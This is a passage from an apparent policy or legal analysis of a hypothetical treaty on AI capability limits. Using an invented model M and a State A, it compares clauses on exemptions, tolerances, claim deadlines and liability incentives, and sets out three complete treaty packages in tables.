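That would prevent major retraining but not light fine-tuning like that of Ye and colleagues, who trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 817 examples. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word. If each example had 10,000 tokens and the model went through them all ten times, training would take about 1.6 × 10^19 operations, which is less than a six-thousandth of the limit and far too little to require monitoring.

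A capability treaty could treat the two kinds of early release differently:

> *This treaty does not apply to weights made public before 1 January 2028. By 1 July 2028, each party shall end access to any over-limit hosted model released before that date. A fine-tuned version published later is a new release.*

The exemption would protect State A if M's weights came out in November 2027, but it would also encourage a rush to publish in December. The parties could reduce the rush by exempting only weights made public before they signed the treaty. Article 28 of the Vienna Convention lets them agree to this. They would still need to choose a duty that State A can perform, such as taking down the file.

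### Small excesses and old claims

A tolerance would have some statistical justification. If a model has a 50 percent chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and the results are independent, its score will typically vary by about five tasks from one run to the next (√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5). A clause could say:

> *An unintended excess of up to five tasks is not a breach, for no more than two models per party each year.*

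The American and Soviet understanding on their nuclear test limit also tolerated one or two slight breaches a year. This clause would not cover M, which is 14 tasks over the limit. It would help State A if the best score anyone could get from M were 53. But developers would soon treat 55 as the real limit unless the clause required an official score below 50.

For old claims, the parties have to choose between a deadline for *suing* and a deadline for *evidence*:

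> *No party may bring a claim about a release more than ten years after it. A result obtained with a method first published more than two years after the release does not show that the release was a breach.*

The ten-year deadline matches the current anti-doping rule. The second sentence would not protect State A in the base case, because the scaffold appeared after fifteen months, but a one-year cut-off would. Neither deadline should apply to results that a government or developer concealed, since they could otherwise benefit from hiding a bad score until the time ran out.

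Claims may also outlast the treaty. Finke recommends that an agreement to limit AI should end after five years unless the parties renew it, and that a state should be able to withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. He chose four months because the fastest large data centre took about that long to build, and a state outside the agreement might catch up in that time. If the invented treaty had the same terms, State A could give notice on 1 July 2029 and leave by November. The parties would be wise to state that withdrawal does not cancel responsibility for earlier releases, although the general law of treaties already supports that position.

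### What each rule rewards

A safe harbour gives State A a reason to prefer a weak test. Its developer wants to sell M, and a score of 31 protects both the state and the developer. If the procedure lets testers choose between one attempt per task and fifty, State A's office has a strong incentive to choose one attempt. It would help to have another party's laboratory repeat the test, or to protect only models tested with current methods. Both would slow releases, and the first would give a foreign government access to an unreleased model.

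Strict liability has the opposite problem, because it can discourage a state from reporting that a model is over the limit. Suppose State A privately learns that M can reach 64, that full reparation would cost $100 million, and that others have a 40 percent chance of finding out. Reporting would cost $100 million, while silence has an expected cost of $40 million. The parties could reduce liability for results that a state reports itself, but they would have to reduce it to less than $40 million to make reporting cheaper. They could instead add a penalty for concealment, which would have to exceed $150 million, because a 40 percent chance of paying $250 million in total has an expected cost of $100 million, the same as reporting.

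Public weights raise the chance of discovery because anyone can run the tests. If that chance is 90 percent, silence would have an expected cost of $90 million, and a modest penalty reduction for honest reporting would be enough to make reporting cheaper. The calculation leaves out loyalty, reputation and the harm that an early warning might prevent, any of which could lead a government to report anyway. It also leaves out states that never re-test. A government that expects to pay for whatever it finds has a reason not to fund re-testing, so a treaty that requires reporting should also require re-testing.

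A test that changes often makes planning difficult for developers. Scholefield and colleagues report proposals to review limits on training computing every year or even every couple of months. If the parties revised a capability test every two months, a developer that needed eight months to prepare a model could face four versions before release. Applying the version in force on the day the developer submits the model would solve this, as long as the submission expired after, say, 90 days. Without an expiry date, developers could submit early drafts of many models just to keep the old test.

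### Three complete packages

Each clause changes the effect of the others, so comparing whole treaties makes more sense than comparing single clauses. The *fixed test* treaty favours certainty, the *strict limit* treaty favours the states exposed to the model, and the *release and review* treaty separates responsibility for the release from duties that arise later.

| Choice | Fixed test | Strict limit | Release and review |
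|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "able" | Score under version 1.0 | Any method, whenever found | Methods public at release, within a set budget |
| Safe harbour | Not needed | None | For the release, if testers used the current procedure and disclosed their results |
| Highest official score for release | 49 | 49 | 35 open-weight, 45 hosted |
| Re-testing | None | None | Yearly, and after each newly listed method |
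| Notice of a late finding | None | 14 days | 14 days, with reduced liability for self-reporting |
| Hosted model after a late finding | May stay open | Must close at once | Must close or drop below the limit within 30 days |
| Releases before 2028 | Exempt | Exempt, but files and services under the party's control must go | Weights exempt, six months for hosted models |
| Tolerance | None | None | Five tasks, twice a year |
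| Deadline for claims | Two years | None | Ten years |

The next table applies the packages to M. It assumes that no method available in March 2028 could get M to 50 tasks, except in the missed-technique variant.

| Case | Fixed test | Strict limit | Release and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | No breach | Breach from 1 March 2028 | No breach at release; notice due by 15 June 2029 |
| Early release | No breach | No breach at release; breach from 1 January 2028 if the file stays on servers State A controls | No breach; notice due by 15 June 2029 |
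| Stricter test | No breach; the new version covers later releases | Breach from 1 March 2028 | No breach at release; the new version applies when State A re-tests M |
| Hosted model | No breach; M may stay online | Breach from 1 March 2028 until M closes | No breach at launch; breach from 1 July 2029 if M is still online and over the limit |
| Missed technique | No breach, unless version 1.0 required the technique | Breach from 1 March 2028 | Breach from 1 March 2028 if the procedure required the technique; otherwise the safe harbour applies |

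*Fixed test* is the cheapest to run and probably the easiest to sign, but it lets M reach 64 without any government having to tell another. *Strict limit* gives the strongest protection on paper, but a cautious government would refuse almost every open-weight release, and a less cautious one would not check models after release.

*Release and review* seems the best of the three for hosted models. State A can permit a model in good faith and correct the mistake later, and it loses its protection only if it tests the model poorly or fails to act. The drawbacks are the need for a permanent technical body, frequent re-tests and many arguments about which methods belong in the procedure.

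It does much less about open-weight models. In the base case, M stays in circulation, State A is not responsible for the release, and a hospital attacked with M's help has no claim arising from the release. The parties could cover part of the hospital's loss with a levy on open-weight releases. A levy of $5 million on each of twenty releases a year would raise $100 million annually, though a flat fee would be much harder on a university than on a large company.

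The package also depends on who can list a new method. If listing required consensus, State A could block the listing of M's scaffold. Scher and colleagues let the head of their technical body make urgent changes to computing thresholds immediately, but the changes lapse after 30 days unless the executive council, initially the United States and China, approves them. Under that rule, if the body listed M's scaffold on 5 June 2029, the listing could lapse on 5 July, but the sample re-testing clause would give State A until 4 August to re-test M. An urgent listing would therefore have to last at least 60 days.
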